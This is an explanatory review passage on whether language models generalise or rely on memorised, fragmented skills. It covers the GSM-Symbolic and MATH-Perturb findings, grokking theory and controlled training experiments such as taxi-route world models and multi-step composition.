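Chance also affects the comparison with the originals. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Even these results are shaky, because the published table appears to contain a copying error. It gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version identical scores and standard deviations on the variants, and does the same for the two versions of Gemma-7b, one of the three models that got worse.

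However, a test with 100 originals can easily miss a real fall of five points. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also pooled the models, using one from each family to avoid counting closely related models twice. The pooled result gave some evidence of a fall, significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Their other objection was that the variants require harder arithmetic. One template comes from a problem about 62 toys, but its variants have between 100 and 500, so the template cannot reproduce the original. They used a separate test of plain addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new range, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate for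 Phi-3.5-mini may be too pessimistic, since the model solved 88% of the original problems. It also comes from only one of the hundred templates, which can't represent the rest.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they chose number ranges close to the originals, where models still calculate accurately. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions.

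In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a better statistical method, which allows for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change for eight models, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result at the 5% level. They also confirmed that numbers in the variants tend to be larger than in the originals. Once they adjusted for this, the fall remained significant for only four of the eight.

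Długosz and colleagues then tried something more informative. The standard prompt contains eight worked examples in the usual GSM8K style, and they rewrote the solutions in four other styles. For five of the eight models, the fall was no longer significant with any of the new styles. The details suggest different causes for different models:

- *Arithmetic.* Phi-2's fall disappeared when it wrote Python code and left the calculation to a computer.
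- *Keeping track of quantities.* Gemma-2b's fall disappeared when the examples began with a list of the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- *Learned patterns.* Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B coped fairly well with larger numbers and fell only with the standard prompt. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for this except that the models were reproducing patterns from training.

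If a familiar style of prompt calls up a familiar solution, that would be close to claim 3. But these explanations are guesses from the models' behaviour, and Długosz and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models were just very sensitive to format. The fall may also be nearly the same size with two prompts, even if it is significant with only one of them. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and came from the original 2024 list.

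Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and to 44.8% with two, and they took the accelerating fall as a sign of pattern matching. Ivanova and colleagues answer that more calculations mean more chances of error, even if the model chooses every operation correctly. That explains why accuracy falls, but a constant error rate per step would make each successive drop smaller. For the drops to grow, the added clauses would have to bring harder steps or several steps at once. This is quite possible, since one of them introduces a 25% discount that applies only above a certain total. By contrast, o1-preview scored 94% with two added clauses.

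### Remembered answers and remembered methods

*Contamination* means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. GSM8K has been on the internet for years, so Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as a possible cause of the falls they saw. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the originals and solves 80% of all other problems with a sound general method. On the originals it will score

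0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84

and on the variants 0.80. The fall of 4 points comes entirely from the memorised answers, and the method works as well as ever. Contamination could also explain why new names did less harm than new numbers. If only the names change, the memorised answer is still correct.

Researchers can detect memorised answers by testing models on problems they cannot have seen, such as GSM1K, an unreleased set written in the style of GSM8K. But a model that has merely memorised a *method* for each type of problem will also solve new problems of a familiar type. Detecting this requires problems that look familiar but need a different method.

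Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) created both kinds of variant in *MATH-Perturb*. They started from 279 problems at the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem. The *simple* edit changes the answer but leaves the method intact, and the *hard* edit makes the original method fail.

The original problems consist of 164 from the part of MATH meant for training models and 115 from the part meant for testing them. Comparing the two parts is a rough way to separate remembered answers from remembered methods. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the originals and the simple variants.

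| Model | Originals, training part | Originals, test part | Simple variants, training part | Simple variants, test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 24.3 | 35.4 | 26.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3 | 27.0 | 42.1 | 27.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 97.4 |

MetaMath-13B did far better on original problems from the training part, but a small edit removed this advantage. It had probably memorised the answers or whole solutions. Mathstral-7B had a similar advantage and kept nearly all of it on the simple variants, even though every answer had changed. It seems to have memorised something more general, such as how to solve problems of that type. On the hard variants, where the old method fails, its advantage shrank to about 4 points (16.5% against 12.2%). Llama-3.1-8B falls between these two models.

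The pattern hints at remembered answers, but the samples are small, and problems in the training part might just be a little easier for weak models. There is no sign of remembered answers for o1-mini. It was about as accurate on the simple variants as on the originals, so for this model, too, changes that leave the method intact did not measurably reduce accuracy.

### When the familiar method stops working

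The hard variants are the most direct behavioural test of whether models apply a familiar method where it no longer works. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, so the second must sit in the middle. Each of the 10 groups of neighbours then allows two orders, which gives 20 of the 720 possible ordered choices and an answer of 1/36.

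Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that all three must therefore sit consecutively, and it repeated the original calculation to get 1/12. This error is expected if surface features select the method (claim 3), because the new problem shares nearly all of them with the original. But it could also be an ordinary slip in reasoning. The three people do have to sit consecutively, and the mistake was to treat that as enough. When Huang and colleagues repeated the question 20 times, Sonnet answered correctly in half the runs, and only 30% of its errors were this one.

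All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. GPT-4o dropped from 67.0% on the originals to 39.4%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 92.5% to 78.1%, and o1-mini from 94.3% to 78.5%. The hard variants are meant to require more advanced mathematics, so these drops alone do not show that the models misapplied old methods.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues looked at hard variants that a model failed after solving an easier version of the same problem. They inspected 20 of these errors by hand for each of two models, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Sonnet's to memorisation. Some solutions ignored the changed condition, and some used the old technique without checking that it still applied. Others answered the original problem, even though it was not in the prompt.

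Failures of this type occurred on 20–47% of all problems, depending on the model. If o1-mini was near the bottom of that range, memorised methods made it fail about 8% of the benchmark's problems, which is roughly half of its 16-point fall. However, the 40% figure comes from only 20 inspected errors, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Huang and colleagues also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make models worse on the hard variant. This is some evidence for claim 3, because it suggests that a worked example resembling the problem can lead a model to the wrong method. However, a single general mechanism that copies the approach of an example in the prompt would make the same mistake, so the result does not show that the model has a separate circuit for each method.

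The gap persisted in o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which matters because these models had almost no trouble with the simple variants. Huang and colleagues expected memorised methods to become the next bottleneck as models made fewer ordinary errors. The scores date from February 2025, so later reasoning models may well have narrowed the gap.

### Clauses that change nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to their problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, Phi-3-mini's score fell from 80.7% to 18.0%, GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Most models improved little when the prompt included eight solved variants of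 the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

These falls are much too large to be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse. Harder arithmetic doesn't explain the falls either, because the correct calculation stays the same.

But some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used 945 new problems with clauses written by Opus 4.6. Scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer. It rejected, for instance, a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead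 of 3-pointers". Only 117 problems passed, and on those the three models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

So recent models show no measurable gap for clauses that are clearly irrelevant. But with only 117 problems, the test could have missed a true fall of a few points. The filter may also have removed too much, because the clauses that mislead one language model might be the kind that another would classify as ambiguous. A second, more lenient audit kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the falls were still not significant.

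*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* presents this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o, which was in the original study, also had no measurable fall on the filtered problems, so the improvement seems to come from clearer problems rather than better models. The kiwi example fits this account less easily, since small kiwis are still kiwis. The post argues that a reader may reasonably take the mention of their size as a hint to leave them out. Without the original problems, outsiders can't check how many of the 2024 errors came from clauses that could be read this way.

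## Why training might produce fragments

Behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model holds one skill in several circuits (claim 1) and learned each from a narrow set of contexts (claim 2). We can also ask whether training would be expected to produce such circuits. Most of the theory comes from small networks that learn a single task, where it is easier to tell memorised answers from a general mechanism.

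### Grokking

A common task is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, and the right answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. That makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems. Researchers train a small transformer on some of them, over and over, and test it on the rest. The network soon solves every training problem but almost none of the others, so it has memorised the answers. If training goes on for long enough, its accuracy on the unseen problems climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

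Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network and found a general mechanism based on trigonometry. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that they divided the process into three stages: the network memorises the examples, then gradually forms the general circuit, and finally removes the memorised answers.

In grokking, the same network can hold memorised pieces or a general mechanism, depending on when training stops. Until we know what causes the change, grokking is hard to use as evidence for either side.

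### The cost of memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by what each kind of circuit costs. Training often includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights and one form of *regularisation* (pressure against overfitting). The network then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ · ½‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of all its weights, ‖θ‖ is the length of that list as a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

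Even after the network gets every answer right, prediction error keeps falling as it gives the right answers higher scores. But higher scores generally take larger weights, which the penalty discourages. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores from small weights. When a memorising circuit and a general one both solve the training problems, training can reduce the loss further by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

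Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its weights must grow with the training set. A general mechanism already solves the new examples and can stay as it is. As a simplification, suppose that a general mechanism has a fixed cost C and that memorising costs m per example. With D examples, the general mechanism is cheaper when

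m · D > C, or D > C/m

If C is 1,000 arbitrary units and m is 0.5, the crossover comes at 2,000 examples. Memorising 500 examples takes only 250 units, but memorising 8,000 takes 4,000. In a real network the amounts don't add up this neatly, and they vary with the random starting weights.

For generalisation to be delayed, the general circuit must be both more efficient than the memorising one and slower to learn. In a simulation where both circuits developed at the same speed, this delay, known as grokking, disappeared.

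Varma and colleagues tested the theory on the clock task. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks with only the general mechanism did not. The theory also implies that a network should return to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its original data. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal, which they call *ungrokking*. Accuracy on unseen problems collapsed when the amount of data was below a fairly sharp threshold. The strength of the weight decay, λ, did not change the threshold, which fits the theory, since λ does not affect which circuit needs smaller weights to reach the same scores.

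Near the crossover, a network might keep both circuits. In at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training problems, the network settled at middling accuracy on unseen problems, which Varma and colleagues interpret as a mixture of memorising and generalising. This *semi-grokking* is the closest their theory comes to fragmentation within one skill, but it was rare even at data sizes chosen to produce it. A general mechanism can also coexist with memorised exceptions. According to the same 2024 survey, Doshi and colleagues found memorisation alongside generalisation in small networks trained on slightly corrupted data.

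Fragmentation in the sense of claim 1 would involve circuits of intermediate scope. For example, a circuit that handles only prices with a dollar sign covers far more than one memorised sum but far less than all price arithmetic. The theory assumes that no such intermediate circuits exist, though Varma and colleagues expect realistic training to involve many kinds of circuit with a wide range of efficiencies. Their result therefore explains why a network might abandon memorised answers, but does not predict whether it would have one circuit or two for Tom's two price formats. They also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, usually more slowly, so some other pressure must be able to have a similar effect.

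### Larger models and mixed tasks

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended this account to models of different sizes. Larger models can memorise more but need fewer examples before they generalise. On the clock task, a network with vectors of length 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen problems after training on 3,000 examples, while one with vectors of length 32 needed 4,000. The outcome depends on how the size of the training set compares with the most the model can memorise and with the crossover size.

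| Training set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Too large to memorise | The model memorises part of it, then partly generalises |
| Small enough to memorise, but above the crossover | It memorises everything, then generalises |
| Near the crossover | It ends with a mixture and middling accuracy |
| Below the crossover | It only memorises |

In the experiment most relevant to language models, Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a network on 3,000 clock additions together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions whose answers were random and could only be memorised. The network had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition than when it learned addition alone. They suggest that a model needs spare capacity after storing the random answers, and point out that language models also have to memorise many facts while learning general skills. However, doubling the number of random answers hardly changed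 the model size required, which fits this explanation poorly, though a larger increase might have had more effect.

The experiment suggests that a model could have a general mechanism for some skills and only memorised answers for others, depending on its size. It gives no reason to expect several partial circuits for addition, except for the mixture near the crossover.

A network may also skip the memorising stage. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to generalise on clock division, and how long they took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Small models generalised at once, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data. Larger models memorised faster, so they tended to memorise first and generalise later. But with more than 19,000 training problems, no model size they tried showed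 a delay in all ten runs.

If that carries over to language models, a model might learn a skill with very many training examples without ever going through a stage of memorising answers. It may well not carry over, because ordinary text has many overlapping rules rather than the one exact rule of clock division.

### Skills as discrete units

A different theory tries to explain why a language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, while some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn units of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, which a model either has or lacks entirely. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If the k-th quantum is useful in a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that has the first n quanta still has an avoidable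 error roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The average error therefore falls smoothly because it combines many small, sudden gains.

They demonstrated this on an artificial data set with 500 subtasks. Each input had a switch that indicated the subtask, followed by 100 bits. The answer was whether three of those bits, which were specific to the subtask, contained an odd or even number of ones. With α = 0.4, the 100th subtask was 100^1.4 ≈ 630 times rarer than the first. If every subtask takes the same number of examples to learn, the 100th needs a data set 630 times as large. Networks did learn the subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency.

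This resembles claims 2 and 3, because each narrow skill is learned from its own examples and a switch chooses among them. But these subtasks require different computations, whereas "$5" and "5 dollars" require the same one, and the model doesn't specify whether they would belong to one quantum or two. It predicts separate skills, but it predicts fragments within a skill only if we assume that training has already divided the skill by format.

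Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a small language model by taking 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouping those whose predictions depended on its weights in similar ways. In one group, the model was continuing numbered sequences, and the numbers varied widely, which suggests a shared skill. In most groups, however, it was predicting the same token each time, usually for one recognisable reason. That would fit narrower circuits, but the method is too crude to show where one circuit stops and another begins.

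Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, so either each prediction depends on many quanta or learning is gradual. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps.

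### Gwern's proposal

Gwern's account does predict fragments within one skill, such as the partial heuristics for arithmetic described earlier. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, begun in 2024 and published in 2026, he argues that standard training settles on the nearest solution that fits the data well by memorising it. He proposes training a vastly larger model on a small, varied and carefully filtered data set, with strong regularisation and a very high *learning rate* (the size of each change to the weights). These large changes would "catapult" the model out of poor solutions until it reached one that generalises. He also expects such a model to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors).

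Gwern rates his own proposal "unlikely", and no one has reported a test at the scale he has in mind. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, thinks the big AI companies have probably not tried it, because a model with a hundred trillion parameters would cost billions of dollars and might look like a failure for months. As evidence against the proposal, he notes that neither the yearly BabyLM challenge, in which teams train models on very little text, nor a 9-billion-parameter model trained on limited data has produced a great leap in generalisation. He expects Gwern to reply that these models were far too small.

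The two writers seem to disagree about what the successful run would look like. Goedecke describes ordinary grokking, in which a huge model first memorises nearly everything and then finds the rule. Gwern says his model would perform poorly until late in training and fail to memorise much. Researchers could tell the two apart early from the training error, which should fall quickly in Goedecke's version and stay high in Gwern's.

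The small-network results support only part of the plan. Larger models did need less data to generalise, which supports Gwern's proposal to use an enormous model. But at any given model size, cutting the data makes memorising easier, and in the ungrokking experiments it destroyed a general mechanism the network already had. Song and Ye's networks could generalise without any delay, so a lack of grokking on abundant data does not show a lack of generalisation. The mixed-task experiment supports Gwern's argument more. If there is always another fact to memorise, a model may keep improving for a long time without finding the general rule.

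### The case for sharing

The main theoretical objection to fragmentation is that it uses more resources than a shared mechanism. Suppose again that a general mechanism for price arithmetic takes 1,000 units, and that prices come in ten formats. Ten separate circuits of that size would take 10,000. A model could instead learn the mechanism once and add a small converter for each format, which turns "5 dollars" into the same internal representation as "$5". At 20 units per converter, the total is 1,200. Separate circuits could share some parts or be simpler than a general one, but they would have to average 120 units or fewer to match that total.

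The small transformers in Song and Ye's study could store about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model that Michaud and colleagues examined, with 6.4 billion parameters, could store about 5 billion bits. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it had room for roughly one bit per 60 tokens. The rate may be different for a large language model, but even if it were ten times higher, the model could memorise only a small part of its data. To predict any of the rest correctly, it must reuse something it has learned.

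Small networks find compact solutions under this pressure. For several versions of clock division, the smallest models that solved both the training and unseen problems had slightly less estimated capacity than memorising the training answers would require.

Training could still produce separate circuits, because it doesn't compare two complete designs and choose the more efficient one. It makes small changes to the weights, each of which lowers the loss a little. Once two separate circuits both work, merging them would barely reduce prediction error, and weight decay may be too weak to merge them. Superposition also reduces the capacity needed to keep many circuits in one network. This argument is reasonable if the model learns both formats at about the same time. But if it already has a working circuit for "$5" when it starts to learn "5 dollars", adding a converter seems to require a much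 smaller change than building a second circuit.

Sharing does not save capacity in every context, though. At 0.5 units per memorised example and 20 per converter, a converter saves capacity only for a format with more than 40 examples. On the capacity argument, we should therefore also expect memorised fragments in rare contexts, alongside a shared mechanism for common ones.

Both sides can therefore explain failures in rare contexts, such as GPT-4's trouble with base 9. They make different predictions elsewhere:

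- *Two frequent contexts.* Sharing predicts that the ablation test for claim 1 will find one mechanism behind both "$5" and "5 dollars", and fragmentation predicts that it will find two.
- *A new context for an old skill.* If the model only has to learn a converter, a few examples should be enough. If it has to build another circuit, it should need about as many examples as it did for the first context.

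Tom's problem is hard to explain with the capacity argument, because "dollars" is so common that the model should have a good converter for it. If the model does use a shared mechanism, either the converter is unreliable or the error arose somewhere else.

### Signs of grokking in language models

In ordinary pretraining, unlike in the clock experiments, the model sees most texts about once and never reaches a point where it has solved the whole training set. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. For mathematics, code, common sense and science, scores on benchmark questions began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many related training texts. The timing differed between groups of texts,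 and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

A text counts as "memorised" here once the model's error on it becomes small and stays small, even if the model has not yet seen it. The delay may then only show that answering mathematics questions is harder than predicting mathematical prose. Li and colleagues also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, which guaranteed a jump at that point and explains some of the sudden improvement. Goedecke objects more broadly that if a model needs some memorised material before it can generalise, ordinary learning will look like grokking.

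Their measurements inside the model are more useful for judging whether related texts share computations. They recorded which experts OLMoE used for a text in each layer, and called this sequence the text's pathway. Pathways diverged as the model memorised texts, then grew more alike for related texts after the error had levelled off. The change was strongest in the early layers, while pathways in the last layer became less alike. We would expect this if training gradually replaced separate computations with shared ones, at least in the early layers. But two texts can use the same expert without using the same circuit. The similarity of pathways also correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, but this is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that change steadily over a handful of checkpoints will correlate.

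Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied grammar, where a rule is easier to separate from a memorised phrase. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and picked out the shortest phrase in each sentence that contains the contrast. They then used what the model had been exposed to in training to create a substitute for the usual split between training and test examples. Generalisation came late for five grammatical phenomena, and most of the improvement in how compactly the model encoded the held-out examples happened during the delay. That supports the idea that compression and generalisation go together. However, the model's internal representation of the grammatical concepts grew to occupy more dimensions, which doesn't obviously suggest that several circuits merged into one.

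## Training experiments in which the data are known

Claim 2, that each circuit comes from a narrow set of training contexts, is hard to test on commercial models, so some researchers train models on data they generate themselves. They can then compare a test problem with every training example, and leave out one kind of example to see how the model behaves without it.

### Counting familiar steps in multiplication

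In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether transformers solve multi-step problems with a general procedure or by matching parts of each problem to training examples. Their three tasks were multiplying numbers of up to five digits, working out from clues who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without taking any two that are next to each other.

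Without extra training, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to almost zero as the problems grew. To control the data, Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on their own examples, including 1.8 million multiplications that covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size. GPT-3 then solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on solutions with every step written out produced the same pattern. Much longer training, which cost $50,000 for the version without written steps, showed no sign of grokking.

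To look for familiar pieces, they drew each problem as a task graph. This is a simplified graph for 7 × 49:

```
 9 ─┬─ 9 × 7 = 63 ─┬─ write 3 ─────────────────┐
 7 ─┤              └─ carry 6 ─┐               ├─ 343
 4 ─┴─ 4 × 7 = 28 ─────────────┴─ 28 + 6 = 34 ─┘
```

For each intermediate result, they took the subgraph of everything that leads to it. The subgraph for "carry 6" contains 9, 7 and 63. The subgraph for 34 also contains 4, 28 and the carry. They counted how often an identical subgraph occurred in the training problems. Even if 7 × 49 was missing from the training data, the subgraph for 34 would occur in 7 × 149, which begins with the same steps.

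In the multiplication and list tasks, these subgraphs appeared in training significantly more often for problems that the model solved than for problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the correct answers may come from pattern matching rather than general reasoning.

The count may be flawed because its formal definition uses the graph that the model wrote out. If the model wrote "9 × 7 = 64", that step could not match anything in the training data, where every step is correct, so wrong solutions would automatically get lower counts. The paper also describes the count as covering the steps *needed* to solve a problem, which would avoid this, so it is unclear how much of the link between low counts and wrong solutions is automatic.

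Even a clean count would show only that correct answers correlate with familiar pieces of the task, and a single multiplication circuit with unreliable inputs could produce the same correlation. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they were limited to correlations because they had no access to the models' activations.

They also looked for shortcuts to single digits of the answer. If X is some part of the input and Y is a digit of the answer, the *relative information gain* is

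(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is what remains of it once X is known. A value of 1 means that X determines Y completely. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so 9 and 7 are enough to get the 3 in 343. The models did pick up this pattern, along with a less reliable one that links the first digits. This explains why a wrong answer often has the right digits at both ends, and it is what we would expect from a collection of narrow pieces. But the last-digit rule is also a step in the correct method, so a model that uses it may be on the way to a general mechanism.

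When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size left out of the fine-tuning data for this test, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps. The model must have reached those answers some other way. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorised many products during pretraining. If so, the data in this experiment were only partly known, because the researchers could count the fine-tuning examples but not the earlier ones.

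### Facts that do not combine

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know what data it has seen, and they can also examine its activations. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts. In the *composition* task, the model learns facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing down the middle step. In the *comparison* task, it learns facts such as people's ages and has to say which of two people is younger.

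The training data contained all the individual facts but only some of the conclusions that follow from them. Some facts (5% for composition and 10% for comparison) were not used in any of these conclusions. Wang and colleagues could therefore test the model on new conclusions from facts it had been trained to combine, and on conclusions from facts it had only seen alone.

On composition, the model could solve its training examples after about 14,000 steps, but it reached at most 9.2% accuracy on new conclusions from practised facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of these conclusions right. With facts it had only seen alone, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. On comparison, it eventually succeeded with both kinds of fact.

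Activation patching revealed why. In the composition task, the model looks up the first fact in its lower layers, which gives "Michelle", and the second fact in its upper layers. Information only moves upwards through the layers, so the upper layers can't look up a fact stored in the lower ones and need their own copy of "Michelle was born in 1964". Training rewards the model for storing that copy only if some training example uses the fact as the second step. If the fact appeared only on its own in training, the model still finds "Michelle" but can't retrieve her birth year. Comparison needs no second copy, because the model looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. When Wang and colleagues made the layers share weights, so that a fact stored once was available at both steps, composition with these facts improved.

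The failure on composition outwardly resembles the one in *Faith and Fate*, because the model succeeds only if it has practised similar combinations. However, the model has a circuit that combines facts in pairs it has never seen, provided that the upper layers contain the second fact, so it has not simply memorised pairs. This result supports part of claim 2, because the training contexts determined where the circuit works. The two copies of a fact are also a mild form of fragmentation. The result does not support claims 3 and 4, because the model does not run the wrong circuit and has no better one to switch to.

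In the same experiment, how quickly the model generalised depended on the number of conclusions per fact, not on the total amount of data. If the training data contain 7.2 conclusions for every fact, a model that memorises everything has to store 8.2 items per fact, counting the fact itself. The combining circuit needs at most two copies of each fact. Adding more facts with the same number of conclusions each doesn't change this comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore think that the threshold in earlier theories of grokking depends on the mix of data rather than its size.

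### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also look competent because ordinary tests cover only familiar situations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was text giving the start and destination, followed by turns such as "N" and "SW". The models never saw a map. Some trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes computed with randomly altered street lengths, and others on random walks.

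All the models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated two different routes alike when both had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, but the shortest-route model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

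They also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Detours had dramatic effects on the models trained on shortest routes. When a detour replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the share of fully legal routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. The training routes had about 38 turns on average, so the chance of at least one detour was

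1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32

A third of the routes included a detour, and the model failed on a third of all routes, which suggests that a single detour nearly always made it fail.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They identified a direction in its vectors for each intersection and tested whether the model used it. Partway through a route, they changed the vector so that it encoded a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes. When they inserted random intersections instead, this happened in 8%.

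The table combines results from both studies, in per cent.

| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal routes without detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Legal routes with 1% detours | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| Legal routes with 75% detours | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Intersections readable from the vectors | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 |
| Streets readable from the vectors | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 |

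According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model fails because it stops representing its current position correctly. The 4,516 directions that represent intersections are crowded into a small part of the vector space, so they overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, another intersection can become more active, and the model may output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly late in a long route with the destination still far away, a situation that almost never occurred in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues partly repaired the failures by strengthening the signal for the correct position. This raised the share of legal moves or routes in their ordinary test from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under heavy detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

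They also found that comparing two routes to the same place can be misleading. In 94 of the 146 pairs they inspected, the model failed the comparison even though its vectors encoded the correct intersection after both routes.

The random-walk model shows that brittle behaviour does not imply fragmented knowledge. It does activate the wrong item, which resembles misselection, but the items are places on one shared map rather than competing methods. The repair worked by making a signal clearer, without switching the model to another circuit.

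The models trained on shortest routes are better candidates for fragmentation, because researchers could recover only a small part of the map from them. The evidence is mixed, though, because a different method of reading the models in Vafa and colleagues' study identified the current intersection in 91% of cases, even for the shortest-route model.

The random walks probably led to a better map because they were more varied. They also provided far more text than the shortest routes, but the altered shortest routes provided 14 times as much text as the shortest routes and did not lead to a better map. A model trained only on efficient routes can predict them well with little information about the streets they avoid.

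### Known steps in a new combination

Models that write out their steps could in principle combine familiar operations more freely. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models to transform short strings of letters in two steps. One operation, which we'll call *rotate*, moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other, *shift*, moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

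In one experiment, models trained on the combinations rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate were tested on shift–shift. They had seen both operations in both positions. They solved 100% of problems with the familiar combinations but only 0.01% of those with the new one. Their written steps were correct every time, and only the final answers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models trying to follow the most similar combination from training.

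In another experiment, the models were trained only on rotate–shift and then tested on shift–rotate. They always gave the right answer, but the steps they wrote were always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that keeps doing rotate–shift will get the right answer by luck.

These results seem to fit claim 3, since the model applies a familiar recipe where it needs a new one. But a model that has to learn only three recipes can store all three, so its training does little to favour a general way of combining operations. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model is more likely to learn a general method when each part occurs in many combinations.

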